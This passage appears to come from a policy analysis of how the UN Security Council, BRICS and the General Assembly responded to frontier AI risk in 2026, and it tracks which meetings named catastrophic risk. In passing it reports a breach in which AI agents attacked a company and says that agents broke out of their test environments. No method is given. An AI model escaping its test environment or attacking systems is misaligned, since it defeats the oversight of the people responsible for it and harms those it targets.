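Amodei named biological weapons and loss of control as the two main risks. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he thought AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding common tests for dangerous capabilities. Altman also asked for common standards and incident reporting, and said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

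Delangue ran the company that the agents had attacked, but he was the least alarmed of the four. He accepted the need for more transparency, but he considered unequal access to powerful AI a bigger danger than powerful AI itself, and he criticised accounts of the breach that used science-fiction imagery. His response shows that even the victim of a focusing event may not draw the conclusion that campaigners expect. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because it came with fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This complicates the case for tighter limits on frontier models, since limits on what a model will do can hinder defenders too.

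The governments with a veto took four different positions:

| Country | View of the danger | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|
| France | Capabilities must not outrun people's ability to understand, assess and control them | States, through common rules made within the UN |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause | Each government, with countries sharing good practice |
| China | Development and security matter equally | Governments together, through better rules, emergency response and cooperation across borders |
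| Russia | Keeping human control over AI comes first | Each state at home, with international talks by consensus among governments |

Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. France also had a legal argument for bringing the subject to the Council, because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons available to more people, and such threats already fall within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to peace, which opens the way to binding measures. However, the Center on International Cooperation notes that nobody has worked out how the article applies to AI.

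The American speaker, Michael Kratsios, argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and that talks must not "drift toward global governance". A year earlier, his government had dismissed existential risk as a subject in the same chamber. This time it objected mostly to new institutions. Its tone had changed slightly, but Trump's remark about a hoax nine days earlier makes it doubtful that its views had.

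Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative put human control over AI first among ways to reduce risk. That sounds close to Bengio's position, but the Russian representative wanted each state to decide for itself what that control should be, and any dialogue to be intergovernmental. Three of the meeting's four briefers ran companies, and the last condition may have been aimed at them. In earlier years, Russia had also worried that the Council would pre-empt other UN talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons.

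China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke in general terms, whereas his predecessor had at least used the image of a runaway horse in 2023. Britain's new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, went furthest among the permanent members apart from France, telling the Council that technology leaders were right to say that preventing catastrophe could not be left to them.

The discussion rates as "named" rather than reaching the top step because it produced no commitment, body or procedure. RMF24 reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

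Amodei's proposal for a narrow agreement on biological weapons might have had a chance, since the United States had accepted a sentence on the same danger in a G7 text in May. But a company head cannot submit a draft resolution, and in Kingdon's terms, the proposal reached the Council without a government to sponsor it.

### The same news in other forums

Eleven days before the Council met, BRICS leaders adopted a 140-paragraph declaration in New Delhi. The July breach was two months old by then, and China and Russia sit in both bodies, yet the declaration discussed AI only in general terms. BRICS leaders had written about AI at greater length in July 2025, in a separate statement on AI governance issued in Rio de Janeiro. That statement was more specific about the UN's role, national control over digital systems and fair access to technology, but not about severe danger. The breach evidently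 did not lead them to address severe danger in 2026.

Timing is part of the reason, because officials settle most of such a long declaration well in advance. India also held the chair, and it had left severe harm out of the AI summit declaration seven months earlier. Still, two months was enough time to add one sentence if any member had insisted.

The General Assembly's annual debate began on 22 September, the day before the Council meeting. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. The UN observed that questions of control, accountability and fair access were prominent, a point the Center on International Cooperation repeats.

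These figures are poor evidence for the effect of the incidents. The earlier debate took place in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the increase may reflect four years of growing public attention to AI. The count also includes every mention of AI, from hopes that it would improve a country's schools to fears of extinction, and the UN gave no separate figure for speeches about catastrophic risk. It includes Trump, who used his speech to reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The debate rates as "named" on discussion because Guterres had listed runaway AI among the existential threats, and the figure of 128 does not support that rating.

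Only the US–China incident channel came close to a practical response, and its agreed wording was as general as the autumn's G20, San Francisco and APEC texts. Of the 2026 texts described so far, only the G7 digital ministers' declaration named mass-casualty misuse, and it dates from late May, about six weeks before the breach.

This record suggests that an incident alone is not enough to make governments name the risk. Four months may be too short a test, since texts take longer than speeches, and the US Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But Congress already had draft bills on oil spills, while few of these forums seem to have had a sentence on loss of control in any draft.

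### Whether the attention lasted

The Council returned to AI on 24 November 2026, during Latvia's first presidency of the Council. Latvian President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired an open debate on "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". According to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), members were to discuss how AI and uncrewed systems are changing armed conflict, and how the UN could use new technology for early warning, mediation and peacekeeping.

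Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, had told reporters in advance that the Security Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

In the debate, Guterres said that today's wars had become a testing ground for AI targeting and that only people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) reports that he also wanted direct lines of communication between governments to prevent miscalculation. India's ambassador called misuse by terrorists "a matter of grave concern" and asked for human judgment to remain central in the use of autonomous weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).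 Saudi Arabia's representative also warned about terrorist groups and wanted developers to disclose what their systems can and cannot do, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*.

Guterres's sentence on nuclear weapons barely qualifies as "named". The summer's incidents did not prompt it, and he had said much the same in September 2025. Two months after Bengio described agents breaking out of their test environments, the Council again discussed AI mainly as a tool used by soldiers, mediators and terrorists.

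| Council meeting | Presidency | Briefers besides the Secretary-General | Discussed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Clark, Zeng | Named | No text |
| December 2024 | United States | LeCun, Li | General | No text |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Bengio, Choi | Named | No text |
| September 2026 | France | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | Named | No text |
| November 2026 | Latvia | People from the technology sector | Named, narrowly | No text |

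Attention to AI has therefore lasted, but attention to the safety of frontier models has been much less steady. One lasting result of the September meeting may be an informal group of experts on emerging threats, which Latvia and Greece have set up and which was due to meet for the first time in November. The group could become the regular source of technical advice on AI that the Council has lacked. However, its subject is broad, and the two elected members who lead it will leave the Council when their terms end.

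### Breach, presidency or witnesses?

Bengio briefed the Council at both the 2025 and 2026 meetings and gave nearly the same three warnings, so a concerned expert's access to the Council cannot explain why only the second meeting was devoted to frontier AI. The Council's mandate, voting rules and permanent members were also the same, and Trump was president throughout, so these cannot explain the difference either.

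But the breach had also happened by then, France had replaced South Korea as chair, and company heads testified in place of a second academic. These changes were related. France chose the witnesses, and one of them was there because agents had attacked his company.

The presence of companies is the weakest of these explanations. A co-founder of Anthropic briefed in 2023 and a leading Meta scientist in 2024, yet the 2024 meeting was the mildest of all. Altman and Amodei, who run their companies, went further in 2026, but the theme of the meeting had been set before they spoke.

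France's own position also changed. It had left severe harm out of the Paris summit statement in February 2025. At the Council that September, its delegate called AI the great technological revolution of the century and spoke of peace and the common good. A year later, its foreign minister compared AI to the atom. The breach is an obvious reason for the change, but the G7 digital ministers' text, adopted that May under a French presidency, suggests that French policy was already moving. The more capable models released that spring probably mattered as well. The breach may have given French diplomats a vivid example to support a concern they already had, which roughly fits Kingdon's description of people waiting for a policy window.

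The Council's other activities in the autumn of 2026 support the same conclusion. On 2 September, about seven weeks after the breach, members held an informal dialogue on AI that focused on practical uses in preventing and resolving conflict. Three weeks later they discussed loss of control, and in November the battlefield. The breach was known on all three occasions, so it cannot by itself explain the different subjects. Part of the contrast between the first two may be due to the warnings that Amodei, Türk and the Scientific Panel issued in between. The November meeting also came after all of these warnings, and Latvia had chosen its subject.

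Incidents seem to help mainly those governments that already want to raise the issue of catastrophic risk. They also give speakers real examples to cite, so Bengio no longer had to ask members to imagine an AI agent that disobeys. Their effect on adopted texts has so far been too small to show on the scale. An event that killed people might well have a larger effect, as the attacks of 2001 did, but no event in 2026 tested this.

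Britain could use this opening again in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. Miliband told the Council that his government would put AI at the centre of that presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). By then the breach will be at least six months old, and British officials will have to persuade a group whose texts on AI have been general every year since 2024.
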